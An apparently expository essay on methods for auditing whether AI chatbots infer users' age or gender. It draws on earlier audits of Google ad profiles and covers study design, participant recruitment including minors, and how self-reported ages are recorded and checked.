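# Auditing whether AI chatbots infer a user's age or gender, with self-reports as ground truth

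## How audits of advertising profiles checked inferred age and gender

Online services can infer a person's age or gender from behaviour, such as the sites they visit or the words they type, and may use the result to choose what that person sees. AI chatbots receive a lot of this material, since people write to them at length and often about themselves. The companies that run the chatbots are best placed to know whether the chatbots infer a user's age or gender, and how often the inferences are right. Outsiders need another way to find out, and research on online advertising offers one. In these audits, which are checks made from outside the company, researchers ask people their age and gender, have them copy out what the advertising company displays about them, and count how often the two agree.

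### Advertising profiles and the pages that display them

An advertising profile is the set of attributes that an advertising company attaches to an account or a browser to decide which ads to show there. It may hold demographic details (age, gender, location, marital status), interests such as football or Italian cooking, and facts about the person's devices (Caravaca, González-Cabañas and colleagues, 2024, *Overprofiling Analysis on Major Internet Players*). Advertisers describe the audience they want in the same terms, and the company shows each ad to users whose profiles fit. Google's help page for advertisers, *About demographic targeting*, lists six age bands, from 18–24 to 65 and over, and two genders, female and male. Both lists also include "Unknown".

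The help page gives an invented example of how a gender gets into a profile. Sarah likes gardening, and many of the gardening sites she reads have mostly female readers, so Google could put her browser in the female category while she is signed out. Once she signs in, Google may instead use the choices in her settings, so the same label can be either inferred from her reading or self-reported.

Some companies let users see part of their profile on a settings page, which researchers call an ad preference manager. In the summer of 2017, Bashir, Farooq and colleagues visited the websites of dozens of leading advertising firms for *Quantity vs. Quality* and found working pages only at Google, Facebook and the data brokers Oracle BlueKai and Nielsen eXelate. At least three teams have used Google's page to check inferred age and gender.

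What the audits checked depends on whether the age or gender shown on the profile page was inferred or disclosed, which the page may not make clear. An *inference* is an age or gender that a system derived and the person did not state to it. A *disclosure* is one that the person did state, in a chat, at sign-up or through an identity check. Only inferences can be used to test what a company can work out, because a correct disclosure just shows that the company kept the answer on file.

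Users often do not know whether they gave a platform the gender or age in their profile or the platform inferred it. In May 2020 Fosch-Villaronga, Poulsen and colleagues (2021), in *A little bird told me your gender*, had 109 Twitter users look up the gender in their account data and say whether it was right. It was wrong for 19% of them. But 61% did not know whether they had ever given Twitter their gender, and the researchers concede that they cannot assess Twitter's inferences for this group. The 19% is therefore an error rate for the displayed gender, whether users supplied it or Twitter inferred it. Google's help page for My Ad Center, the successor to the page in the older audits, lists gender and age range as account information and describes inference from activity only for other categories, such as parents of toddlers. Someone who repeated the older audits there might mostly be measuring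 what people typed into a form.

Auditors compare the age and gender a platform has inferred for a participant with a *self-report*, the age and gender the participant gives them. A *shown inference* is an inferred value that the user can read on a settings or profile page. A *missing inference* is a case in which the page has no value or has "Unknown". *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026), a study of a US state agency's ads on Google, points out that people without a label are more likely to be non-binary or to have a small online footprint, which is associated with low socioeconomic status. An advertiser who targets only the users Google labels as men or women never reaches them. The paper also notes that the platforms publish no accuracy figures for their labels and that outside audits conflict, so a reader of any one audit needs to check how it measured accuracy.

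### Comparing the page with the person

Tschantz, Egelman and colleagues (2018) believed that their paper, *The Accuracy of the Demographic Inferences Shown on Google's Ad Settings*, was the first to test the page's inferences with a survey. They recruited participants on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and asked about their age, gender, browsing habits, use of privacy tools and attitudes to tracking. Participants also looked at a screenshot of the Ad Settings page and followed instructions to copy the main content of their own page into a web form. Scripts then extracted the inferred age and gender from the pasted text.

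Of 558 people who started the survey, 501 completed it. The researchers excluded 13 who had not pasted the page correctly, three who had not given their own age and gender, and four whose browsers blocked cookies, for whom Google displayed a message that it had no inferences. That left 481 to analyse, of whom 397 were logged in to a Google account and 84 were logged out. The paper's introduction dates the study to 2016, but its results section says participants started on 29 October 2014, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

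The page had two columns, one with the values for ads on Google's own services, such as Search, Gmail and YouTube, and one with the values for ads that Google placed on sites across the web. Each participant therefore supplied four comparisons, two for gender and two for age. The researchers marked each comparison as right, wrong or skipped, with skipped meaning that the page showed "Unknown" or "N/A" instead of a value. The percentages below are shares of all participants in each group, and some rows do not add up to 100 because of rounding.

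| Value on the page | Logged in: right | Logged in: wrong | Logged in: skipped | Logged out: right | Logged out: wrong | Logged out: skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, Google services | 66% | 5% | 29% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Gender, across the web | 74% | 8% | 18% | 21% | 5% | 74% |
| Age, Google services | 67% | 9% | 24% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Age, across the web | 65% | 16% | 18% | 11% | 11% | 79% |

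Tschantz and colleagues conclude that Google is conservative about making predictions and typically right when it makes one. The table supports this conclusion for logged-in users, but only on gender for logged-out users. Google showed an age across the web to 18 of the 84 logged-out participants, and it was wrong about as often as it was right. Accuracy can't be calculated for logged-out users in the services column, because Google showed them nothing there.

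It is harder to tell how much of the logged-in score reflects inference. The page showed a link, "Visit your Google Profile", beside the age and gender in the services column, and those values may well have come, at least in part, from what account holders had entered themselves. That would also explain why the column was empty for everyone who was not logged in. The across-the-web column looks closer to a test of inference, since its values were labeled "Based on the websites you've visited", but the researchers acknowledge that logged-in users may have told Google their age and gender directly.

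They also tested whether Google's inferences were more accurate for some people than others, based on characteristics such as gender, age, clearing cookies and using an ad blocker. With four measures of accuracy and many characteristics to compare, a few associations would look significant by chance, so they split the data by time. In the first 289 responses, the exploratory set, they searched for associations using a chi-squared test, which checks whether two rates differ by more than chance would explain. They then retested only the associations they had found on the remaining 192 responses, the confirmation set. This left nine tests, so they applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests and would lower the customary threshold of 0.05 to about 0.0056.

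None of the associations found in the search survived the second test, though some had looked plausible. Google had shown the right gender across the web to 7% of logged-out participants who used the ad blocker AdBlock, for instance, against 21% of all logged-out participants, and clearing cookies had also seemed to matter. Privacy tools could still make a difference that the test missed, since very few people used some of them (18 logged-in and eight logged-out participants had the tracker blocker Ghostery). A sample of about 500 is enough for an overall rate but can be much too small for comparing groups within it.

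*Analysis of Google Ads Settings Over Time* (Reitinger, Wen and colleagues, 2023) collected each participant's settings page automatically and repeatedly, whereas a pasted page captures only one moment. In late 2022, participants recruited in the United States through the research platform Prolific installed a browser extension and kept it for a week. The extension fetched a person's settings page again after every fifth web page they visited. Of the 223 people who finished, the researchers excluded 23 who had browsed too little and 42 for whom the extension had no settings data. It could collect the page only from people signed in to Google with personalised ads turned on. The extension collected 46,457 copies of the page from the remaining 158 people.

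Google showed a gender for 97% of the 158 participants and an age for 92%. The gender was right for 145 of 152 people, or 95%, and the age band for 129 of 145, or 89%. These percentages cover only people with a value to score, whereas the 2018 percentages cover everyone. Google was right about 21 of the 29 people aged 18–24 and placed the other eight in older bands. It was right about the gender of 90 of 92 women, 55 of 56 men and none of the four non-binary participants, who account for more than half of the seven gender errors. Google could not have labelled those four correctly, because its only gender labels were female and male. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues likewise reported a 100% error rate for Twitter among their handful of non-binary respondents.

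Over a week of repeated fetches, the number of attributes on a participant's page changed in all but two cases. Most of the changes were in interests. Demographic attributes made up only 4% of the additions, and the most frequent of those were employer size, education, marital status and income. A single reading is therefore probably good enough for age and gender most of the time. But the page labelled two participants female on one occasion and male on another, so Reitinger and colleagues dropped both from the gender count. A one-off survey would have counted each as right or wrong, depending on the day.

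Caravaca and colleagues used an extension that showed 154 participants from 25 countries Google's values for their age and gender and had them mark each value correct or incorrect. Participants accepted 119 of 126 genders (94.4%) and 114 of 135 ages (84.4%), not far from the 2023 results. With this method, the auditor doesn't have to match ages to age bands. But the accuracy figures depend on participants' marks rather than on the age and gender they had entered in a form earlier in the session, and a paid participant in a hurry can click "correct" without much thought. Using a script to compare the page with the age a participant has already given avoids this problem.

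### Whether the page shows what the company uses

All these scores measure only what the page shows, and the company decides what to show. Tschantz and colleagues say they could not know whether the values on Ad Settings were the ones Google used to target ads. There was already reason to doubt that the page was complete.

*Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (Datta, Tschantz and Datta, 2015) found that browsing could significantly affect the ads Google served without affecting the user's ad settings page, which the paper calls *opacity*. The experiments used automated browsers that started with an empty history, so that any difference between two groups must come from what the experimenters made them do. In one experiment, 500 browsers visited 100 popular websites about substance abuse while another 500 sat idle. All of them then collected their Google settings pages and the ads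 that Google served on the *Times of India* site. The settings pages listed no interests for either group. However, the browsers that had visited the substance-abuse sites received ads for Watershed, a rehabilitation centre, more than 3,300 times, about 16% of all the ads they saw. The idle browsers received none. A classifier could identify a browser's group from its ads 81% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

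The experiment shows that the page left out something that shaped the ads, but not whether the missing item was strictly an inference. Watershed's own website was among the 100 that the browsers visited, and the researchers suspect remarketing, in which an advertiser pays to show ads to people who have already been to its site. If so, Google could have used a record of the visit without inferring anything about anyone's drinking. The experiment also concerned interests and did not test for a hidden age or gender.

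Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the gender shown on the settings page affected which ads users saw. In May 2014, the researchers set the gender to female for half the simulated users and to male for the other half, then sent all of them to job sites. Google showed ads for a coaching service for executive jobs paying over $200,000 to the male group 1,852 times and to the female group 318 times. The difference was not statistically significant in repeats two months later, and the researchers could not tell whether Google or the advertiser was responsible for it.

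Later work gives another reason not to assume that a company has inferred nothing when its page shows nothing. Reitinger and colleagues used their own software to infer interests from the sites participants visited. Of the distinct interests the software found across all participants, 12% were on sensitive topics, compared with 3% of those on Google's pages. Google may choose not to make such inferences, or it may make them and not display them, and an outside auditor can't tell which.

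A profile can also make the opposite error and display a value that the service never really inferred. *Echoes of Privacy* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Dubois and colleagues, 2024) studied the voice assistants of Google, Amazon and Apple, which resemble chatbots more than a search page does. The study created 200 new accounts, left them unused and checked which labels the companies had attached, using data requests that the companies were legally required to answer. Some of the Google accounts acquired profile labels although nobody had ever spoken to the assistant. Such labels can still be correct by chance. If a service labeled every new account "male", it would be right for every man in the sample, and an auditor who looked only at the rate of agreement could mistake the default for an inference. Including a few unused accounts alongside those of the human participants would reveal the default.

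### What the design needs

The method works where four conditions hold, and each of the studies ran into trouble at the point where one of them was weak.

An audit of this kind needs an inferred value that someone outside the company can read. Google's page showed a word or an age band in a fixed place, so a participant could paste it and a script could find it, although 13 people failed to paste it properly. If a system stores its guess in a form that users cannot open, auditors cannot compare it with the self-report, even with a larger sample.

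Checking an inferred value requires someone who knows the truth about the person it describes. People know their own age and gender, much better than they know their own software. Of the 397 logged-in participants surveyed by Tschantz and colleagues, 100 said they had switched on the browser signal Do Not Track, while the researchers' server detected it from 53. It is harder to establish whose profile is being checked. Among the same 397 participants, 28 shared their computer user account with somebody else. If a profile mixes a mother's browsing with her son's, it may describe the household fairly but count as an error for whichever of them took the survey. Such errors should be more common among participants who share an account or a device, so an auditor who asks about sharing can look for them.

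An audit has to distinguish a profile that lists age or gender as "Unknown" from one with missing data. "Unknown" means the company made no guess, and this label allowed the 2018 study to report that Google made no gender guess across the web for 74% of logged-out users. An empty field may also mean that the page failed to load, the participant had opted out of personalised ads, or the extension broke. An auditor who cannot separate these cases cannot tell how often the company made no guess. Having many participants with no data and no recorded reason is a sign of this problem.

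Finally, the categories on the page have to match those in the questionnaire. Age is usually easy to match, because an auditor who knows that someone is 37 can place them in any set of bands. In the 2018 study, however, Google gave one participant the range 21–35, which straddles two of its usual bands, and the researchers had to drop it. A page that offers only female, male and "Unknown" has no right answer for a non-binary participant. The auditor has to decide before collecting any data whether to count a binary label for that participant as an error, report it separately or leave it out.

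## Choosing which of a chatbot's guesses to audit

Google's settings page gave auditors one obvious thing to score, but a chatbot gives them several candidates, most of them harder to read. An auditor has to pick one before recruiting participants, because "the chatbot infers my gender" can mean different things, and evidence for one meaning may be irrelevant to the others.

Suppose a woman asks ChatGPT to make her draft cover letter more persuasive. She wants to manage a hospital ward, and the letter describes eight years of nursing, a career break and an evening course in management. She doesn't give her name or gender. A human reader might still guess that a woman wrote it, and so might a language model, the system trained on text that produces a chatbot's answers.

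### Five places to find a guess

The guess might appear on a user's settings page. A line there reading "Gender: female" would be a shown inference, which the user could copy out.

The company might also store a guess without showing it to the user. A record attached to her account could hold "female", or a 90% probability of "female", for another part of the service to use. She would not see it in her settings, though she might get it by asking the company for her data.

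An *elicited guess* is one that a model gives when asked. For example, after the model edits a letter, the user or a researcher with a copy of the conversation might ask, "Did a man or a woman write this letter?" The model may name one even if it made no guess about the writer's gender while editing.

Gender might also be readable from the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes the letter, even if it doesn't appear in any text. Researchers can train a *probe*, a small classifier that reads an attribute from the activations, to distinguish letters by women from letters by men.

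Finally, the guess might show only in the answers, as an *implicit inference*. ChatGPT might advise her to explain the career break but not advise a man with the same history to do so. She would see the advice, but not the guess about her gender behind it or what a man would have received.

| Where the guess is | Is there a value to read? | Can an auditor see "no value"? | Can a self-report score it? | Who has access? |
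|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a settings page | Yes | Yes, if the page has a gender or age field that can read "unknown" | Yes | The user and the company; a researcher through the user |
| Stored but not shown | Yes, in the company's records | Only the company can be sure; a gap in the data it hands over is ambiguous | Yes, once somebody obtains the value | The company; the user and then a researcher only if the company releases it |
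| Given on request | Yes, in the reply | Not reliably; a model that declines to answer may still be able to guess | Yes | Anyone who has the conversation and can query the model |
| Inside the model | Only through a probe | No; an ordinary probe gives a label for every input | Yes, but the score belongs to the probe and the model together | The company; a researcher if the model's files are public; not an ordinary user |
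| In a change in the answers | No | No; identical answers could mean no guess or a guess with no effect | No; it can only sort users into groups to compare | The user sees one answer; a researcher or the company can compare many |

Only the settings page satisfies every condition that made the Google audits work. Elicited guesses seem nearly as good, since they come in plain words that an auditor can mark right or wrong, but a refusal to guess is not equivalent to Google's "Unknown". The developer may have trained the model not to comment on people's gender, even when it can infer it.

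### Could infer, did infer, stored, used

Whoever says that a chatbot infers gender may be making any of four claims. For the cover letter, they come out as follows:

- **Could infer:** given the letter, the model is able to name the writer's gender more reliably than some simple rule would.
- **Did infer:** while it was helping with the letter, the system worked out a gender that nobody had asked for.
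- **Stored:** the company kept the value after the conversation ended.
- **Used:** the value changed something, such as the advice she received or the ads beside it.

Most nurses are women, so anyone who guessed "woman" for every nurse's letter would usually be right. A chatbot's elicited guesses have to be more accurate than this simple rule from the first claim before they show that it can infer gender from anything besides the profession.

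None of the other claims follows from the first, since a model that could guess her gender may never do so unprompted. It could also guess and use the guess within a single reply without anything being stored, or the company could store a value that never affects anything. A stored "female" might also be something she disclosed rather than a guess.

Writing on the subject often moves within a few sentences from what a chatbot infers to what companies could do with the inference. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), for example, describes a language model inferring that a user who asks about software development is male, then warns that once chatbots join advertising exchanges, such inferences "can be operationalized" to decide who sees valuable offers of credit, jobs or housing. The warning may be right, but showing that any company does this would require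 separate evidence.

"Used" is the hardest claim to establish, because the cues in a letter can affect the chatbot's output directly. Suppose ChatGPT shows the woman an ad for nursing shoes. If it chose the ad only because her letter is about nursing, it would still show that ad to more women than men, even if no part of the system represented gender. Someone worried about unequal treatment may object either way, but an auditor who says the system *inferred* her gender has to rule out this simpler explanation.

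### What the products display

As of late 2026, neither OpenAI's help pages on ads nor Google's description of what its Gemini chatbot remembers mentions a field showing a gender inferred from chats. Both companies do show users other information that an auditor could mistake for such a field.

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, for adults on its Free and Go plans. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, the ad controls include a "History and Topics" section, which lists the ads a person has viewed or interacted with and the topics ChatGPT uses to make ads more relevant. Every ad also has an "About this ad" option that explains why the user is seeing it. Auditors should open a few of these explanations in a pilot and copy any that mention gender.

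ChatGPT's age category is the easiest target for a self-report audit, and OpenAI is documented to use this inference. It does not show ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s, and it identifies them partly by predicting age.

OpenAI's *US privacy policy*, updated on 10 September 2026, leaves room for a hidden gender inference. OpenAI states there that it does not process sensitive data "for the purpose of inferring characteristics about you", but this does not rule out inferring gender from ordinary data, which may well include a cover letter about nursing. The policy's table of the kinds of personal data OpenAI collects has no row for inferences. That is weak evidence that no inferred gender exists, because the table has no row for estimated ages either, and OpenAI acknowledges in the same policy that it estimates users' ages.

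According to the policy, users may have a legal right to a copy of their personal data, depending on where they live. A participant can request this copy and share it with the auditor. If it includes a gender that the participant never gave, the auditor can score it as a stored inference. If it includes no gender, OpenAI may not have one stored or may not have considered it covered by the request.

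Google states in the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* pages, last updated on 26 October 2026, that it does not use Gemini chats to show ads. Eligible users can open a "memory summary" to read, correct and delete what Gemini "understands about you". Google's description of the summary mentions no set field for age or gender. The summary's text could still mention a user's gender, as could the saved memories of other chatbots, but a summary that omits gender is not equivalent to a field marked "unknown". Users can also get the summary by asking Gemini, "What do you know about me?", but an auditor should prefer the settings page because a chat reply might mix stored details with new guesses.

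Meta tells users that Meta AI, the assistant in its apps, personalises their conversations with information from their profile "such as your age and gender". If Meta AI gave our job applicant advice aimed at women, it could have used the gender listed in her profile instead of inferring it. Anyone testing inference in Meta AI would need to know what each participant's profile contains. According to Meta's help pages, Meta AI can also retain details from chats.

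Meta (2025) also announced that it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to personalise content and ads. It lists topics that it will not use for ads, including religion, health, political views, sexual orientation and ethnic origin. Age and gender are not on the list, so Meta's own rules allow it to use a conversation that touches on gender. It is unclear from the announcement whether Meta infers a user's gender from chats or displays it anywhere.

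Before designing a study around Microsoft's Copilot, Anthropic's Claude, xAI's Grok or any other chatbot, the auditor has to open the profile, memory and ad settings on a test account, look for a field that could hold an age or gender, and request the account's data. Dated screenshots are worth saving because these pages change quickly. For example, the "Topics" in ChatGPT's ad controls were called "Interests" in February.

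### What advertisers can select

Google lets advertisers choose to reach only women. If OpenAI offered that choice on ChatGPT, it would need some value for gender, whether inferred or disclosed, but its documentation describes no such option. OpenAI's *Targeting*, a technical guide for advertisers, covers location, platform (the iPhone app, the Android app or the web) and lists of people that the advertiser supplies. An advertiser in the test described the same gap in mid-2026, in Jon Loomer Digital's *Custom Audiences Come to ChatGPT Ads*: "no age or gender even. Just location." Buying an ad would not show whether OpenAI has such values either, because the reports listed in its *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics* cover views, clicks, spending and conversions (purchases or other actions that the advertiser wants), with no breakdown by age or gender.

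Advertisers can still reach mostly women if they already know who the women are. OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign* explains how to upload customers' email addresses or phone numbers, which OpenAI matches to ChatGPT users. An advertiser can target the list only if at least 25,000 users match. A clothing chain could upload contact details for only its female customers, and ChatGPT would show the ad to women without inferring anybody's gender. An auditor who found that women and men saw different ads would therefore face the same uncertainty as Datta and colleagues did with Google's job ads.

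Advertisers can also write "context hints", short descriptions of what they sell and whom it helps. The published guidance does not appear to prohibit a shop from writing "interview clothes for women returning to work". But the hints are not targeting rules, and OpenAI's *Create Ad Groups for ChatGPT Ads* warns that they do not guarantee delivery to particular audiences.

ChatGPT does not need a gender field to find relevant ads. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes a system that turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent its content) and uses them to look for closely matching ads. A language model also interprets the chat and nominates candidates. That model might infer the writer's gender much as a human reader would, and nominate women's interview clothes without the system recording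 "female". The lack of a gender option therefore shows an auditor that advertisers can't select gender, but gives little evidence about whether the ad system infers it.

### Why ad topics cannot be scored as gender

ChatGPT's topics page may list nothing that an auditor can compare directly with a user's self-reported gender. If the nurse's page lists "nursing", "career coaching" and "running shoes", for example, the auditor must first decide which topics count as female. The page is still tempting to audit because it looks much like the old Google page, and participants can read it and easily paste it into a form.

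Treating a topic as a guess about gender invalidates the measurement. Suppose 100 participants have "nursing" on their pages, and 90 of them are women. If the auditor counts "nursing" as a guess of "female", ChatGPT scores 90%. It would get the same score if OpenAI had never inferred anyone's gender, because the 90% comes from the make-up of the nursing profession and the auditor's own rule. The rule would also record errors that the system didn't make. A man looking for a present for his wife might acquire "women's jewellery" as a topic, which would correctly describe his shopping but count as an error about his gender.

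It is also unclear where a topic came from. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads Go Live With User Ad Controls* (2026) reports that when ads launched, OpenAI told users on the page that their interests would be saved "as you interact and give feedback on ads". Search Engine Land's *A preview of ChatGPT’s ad controls just surfaced* likewise described them as preferences inferred from those interactions. Such a topic may well be an inference about what a person likes, rather than their age or gender. OpenAI now also uses past chats and memories to choose relevant ads if users leave that setting on. So "career coaching" might come from the cover letter or from an ad the nurse tapped last week.

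An empty page also doesn't show that the system tried to guess the user's gender and failed. She may have deleted her ad data or seen too few ads to build up any topics, and OpenAI did not initially offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

Auditors can still use the page to group participants by self-reported gender and test whether women and men tend to get different topics. A difference would not show whether a gender guess produced it.

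### Starting from the claim

The safest way to choose which guess to audit is to write down the sentence the audit is meant to support and look at its verb.

To test the claim that "ChatGPT *can* tell a woman from a man by her cover letter", it is enough to ask ChatGPT to guess. The auditor needs letters from people of known gender, with any statement of gender removed, and a check that the model's guesses are more accurate than those of a simple rule.

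The claim that ChatGPT worked out a user's gender while editing her letter needs evidence that existed before anyone asked ChatGPT what her gender was. A gender value that ChatGPT displayed or stored would be enough, provided that she never disclosed her gender and the value isn't a default for every account. Without such a value, a probe can show that the information was present inside the model, but not that the model used it.

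To test the claim "OpenAI *keeps* a record of her gender", an auditor can check settings pages, saved memories and the reply to a data request. Finding her gender recorded there supports the claim, but not finding it doesn't rule the claim out. Testing "ChatGPT *treats her differently* because it thinks she is a woman" requires comparing the answers it gives when the user's apparent gender changes but the job, experience and wording stay the same.

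The guesses a chatbot makes when asked are by far the easiest evidence to collect, so the most likely mistake is to collect them and then publish a stronger claim than they support. An auditor can catch this mistake by asking whether the results would have looked any different if the claim were false. For example, a model that named the writer's gender correctly for 95 of 100 letters could have done so whether or not it ever guesses gender unprompted, so that score cannot support a claim about whether it guessed a nurse's gender when the nurse only asked for help.

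## Recruiting participants and recording their age and gender

An auditor who has picked a value to check, such as ChatGPT's age category, needs to recruit participants who will report their own age or gender. The audit can find only the mistakes the chatbot makes about these participants, and it counts a label as a mistake when it doesn't match the participant's report.

### Adults, minors or both

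The easiest people to recruit are members of online panels, who have signed up to take surveys for money. Reitinger and colleagues, who accepted only adults, warn that people on such panels are younger, more educated and more comfortable with technology than the general US population.

A chatbot audit can recruit an even narrower group. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analysed ChatGPT histories donated by 80 Prolific users, of whom 72.5% were male and two-thirds were under 35. To qualify, participants needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. Heavy users give a chatbot much more information than new users do, so an audit limited to them will probably overstate how accurate the chatbot's inferences are for the average user. Asking participants how long and how often they have used the chatbot lets the auditor check this.

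The panel's age limit is a bigger problem than its skew. An adults-only panel can reveal when ChatGPT wrongly places an adult under 18, but not when it wrongly places a minor at 18 or over, which leaves the child without the teen protections. The Decoder reported in 2026 that OpenAI's system had misclassified minors as adults in roughly 12% of cases, with about 100 million underage users a week. An audit of adults could not check that 12% figure, however many people joined.

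Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 US children, found that 71% of those aged 13–15 and 77% of those aged 16–17 had used chatbots. But ChatGPT works without signing up, and a child who uses it that way has no account to which ChatGPT could assign an age category. The screening question should therefore be "Do you have your own ChatGPT account that you can open now?" rather than "Do you use ChatGPT?"

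### What including minors involves

Surveys usually reach minors through their parents. For Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI*, the polling company Ipsos invited 3,516 members of its US panel who had earlier said they had a child aged 13–17. It asked each eligible parent for permission to contact one teenager, chosen at random if there were several, and counted a survey as complete only when both parent and teenager had answered. Ipsos surveyed 1,458 pairs in two weeks. Because of the risks of surveying minors, an outside ethics board gave the plan a full review before data collection began. An auditor who recruits minors should allow time for a similar review.

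Both the parent and the child have to agree to the child taking part. The polling company YouGov asked them separately in a survey for Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator (*Children's Online User Ages Wave 4 Quantitative Research Study Technical Report*, 2025). The parent read a page about the survey's purpose and how Ofcom would use the answers, then accepted or declined. If the parent accepted, the child saw a version written for children and had to opt in as well.

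Researchers can also recruit participants through schools. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026), a study of harmful videos on Chinese platforms, surveyed pupils in person at one middle school and one high school. The pupils gave written consent, and the study kept 683 valid responses. Recruiting this way is quick, and pupils can answer without a parent watching. But two schools cannot represent a country, and pupils may be unable to open their chatbot accounts on a school network.

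With minors especially, the auditor should collect as little as possible. An audit of age categories needs the participant's age and gender, the category, the dates and a few facts about the account, but not names or conversations. A screenshot of a settings page may include an email address, so it is safer to have participants select the category from a list. If answers are completely anonymous, though, nobody can tell which ones belong to a participant who wants to withdraw. For this reason, the information sheet for Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (2026) tells participants that they cannot withdraw after submitting their answers. Giving each participant a random code makes withdrawal possible and lets the auditor match a second reading of the account to the first.

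A 15-year-old who looks up their account's age category for the study may discover that ChatGPT treats them as an adult. The auditor and the ethics board should agree beforehand on what to tell the child and the parent.

### Wording the questions

Ofcom asked for day, month and year of birth because a full birth date gives the participant's age on any later day, but it also makes the participant easier to identify. *From Vulnerable to Resilient* (2026), a study of how families respond to online grooming, gave teenagers a questionnaire with single years from 13 to 17, plus "12 or younger" and "18 or older". Whole years are enough for an audit of ChatGPT's age category, except when a 17-year-old turns 18 between answering and reading the page. One extra question for 17-year-olds only covers that case. A band such as 16–20 is useless for this audit because it includes both minors and adults.

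The form shouldn't ask "Are you 18 or over?" or say which ages qualify, because anyone who wants the payment would then know what to answer.

For gender, the same questionnaire offered male, female, a box for self-identification and "Prefer not to answer". One of the 80 participants in the study by Dash and colleagues chose the equivalent of that last option. The auditor has to leave such a person out of the gender comparison but can still use their age. Without that option, some people will quit and others will pick an answer at random, which harms the audit more than a missing answer.

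Participants should report their age and gender before they see any inferred value. Someone who has just read "under 18" may be tempted to give an age that matches or contradicts it. An online form can prevent this by locking the answers before it displays the instructions for finding the inferred values.

The form should also record the dates of the self-report and the reading. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that predictions can change over time and that an account can move into the teen version after its owner has used the adult one. If the two dates are months apart, a category that looks wrong may have been right when the participant gave their age, or vice versa.

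Participants should be asked separately what birth date they gave the provider, because it may differ from their real one. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI adds age prediction to ChatGPT to strengthen teen safety*, the prediction uses any stated age, along with signals such as how old the account is and when its owner is active. If a 15-year-old signed up with her real birth date and her account is labeled "under 18", the label may only repeat what she disclosed. If she claimed to be 19 and got the same label, ChatGPT must have overridden her claim, which is much better evidence of inference. If she claimed to be 19 and the account is labeled "18 and over", the system is wrong about her age, but the error began with her false disclosure.

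Ofcom's wording is a good model. It asks, "What date of birth does your profile have now?" and then reassures children that they won't get in trouble for answering truthfully. A "don't know" option is essential because, of the 1,544 children whose profile ages Ofcom estimated in early 2025, 27% did not know what age they had used when they set up the profile. Participants should also say whether they have verified their age with the provider, since that discloses their age too.

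### How often people misstate their age

Children often give online services a false age. Ofcom's *Children's User Age Wave 3* (2024) measured this with an online survey in August 2024. YouGov asked children aged 8–17 for their real age, the birth date on each of their social media profiles and how long they had had the profile, then calculated their age according to each profile. Of the 1,476 children with a usable answer, 22% had at least one profile with an age of 18 or over, as did 28% of those aged 16–17.

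Some of these children had not claimed to be adults. For example, a child who joined at 11 by claiming to be 13 would be 16 when the platform's records showed 18. Ofcom treats its estimates as minimums, since some children may not admit to a false age. An older figure from Ofcom's *A third of children have false social media age of 18+* (2022) still circulates, but Ofcom later changed the questions and says the results are not directly comparable. It has since cancelled the next survey, saying in *Children's online 'user ages' Wave 5* that the method is "no longer feasible" as new child-protection codes take effect.

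These figures measure how often children lie to platforms, so they shouldn't be used as the error rate of self-reports to researchers. Ofcom could calculate them only by treating the ages that the same children gave YouGov as true. Children have a reason to lie to a service that would otherwise shut them out, but much less reason to lie to a researcher, provided that payment doesn't depend on age. The figures still show that an auditor shouldn't rely on the birth date on an account.

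Careless and joking answers are harder to measure. In Ofcom's 2025 survey, YouGov removed 87 of 1,880 completed responses (4.6%) because the children had left out necessary demographic details or shown signs of answering falsely, such as entering irrelevant text in an open question. Common Sense Media removed 0.8% of responses, eight for missing details and two for rushing. Pew Research Center dropped three people who had skipped at least a third of the questions. The rates differ mostly because the surveys used different removal rules, and none measures lying about age, since a participant who enters a false age passes all these checks. Asking for age at the start and year of birth at the end will catch careless answers but not consistent lies.

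Even a few false ages can distort the measured rate of a rare error. Suppose an adults-only panel of 1,000 includes ten 17-year-olds who lied to join. ChatGPT wrongly labels 1% of the real adults as under 18, which is about ten people, and correctly labels nine of the 17-year-olds as under 18. The auditor counts all 19 labels as mistakes and reports an error rate almost twice the true one. An auditor who can estimate how many participants misreport their age can partly correct for this.

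### Documents, parents and panel records

An auditor who doubts self-reports could get the participants' ages from somewhere else, but each alternative has its own errors.

| Source | Cost | Privacy | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Very low | Needs no name | False, joking or careless answers |
| Parent's report | Low if recruitment already runs through parents | The parent knows about the study and may see the child's answers | Good for age; the parent may not know the child's gender identity |
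| Panel records | Almost none | No new data | Out-of-date entries; any lie told on joining |
| Identity document | High, because somebody has to check each one | Exposes name, photograph and document number | Borrowed or forged documents; may not match the person's gender |
| Age estimate from a face | Moderate | Requires biometric data | Large errors around 18 |

An identity document proves its owner's age, but the person presenting it may not be the owner. In interviews for *From Phreaking to Sneaking* (2026), children described getting past age checks with a parent's ID, a fake school ID or the help of older cousins. Participants in an audit have less to gain from this than children trying to reach a service, but requiring documents would still put off many honest people and leave the auditor holding sensitive files.

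Estimating participants' ages from their faces is worse, because the audit would then compare the chatbot's inference with another inference. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) reports that accuracy tends to be poorest for teenagers and young adults, and that in the worst cases a system could mistake a typical 17-year-old for someone over 20 or for a child of 13 or 14.

Panel records go out of date quickly. Pew Research Center invited only people who had previously said they had a child aged 13–17, but 264 of the 2,331 who responded were ineligible, leaving 2,067. Some of the 264 probably had children who had since turned 18, the age boundary that matters here.

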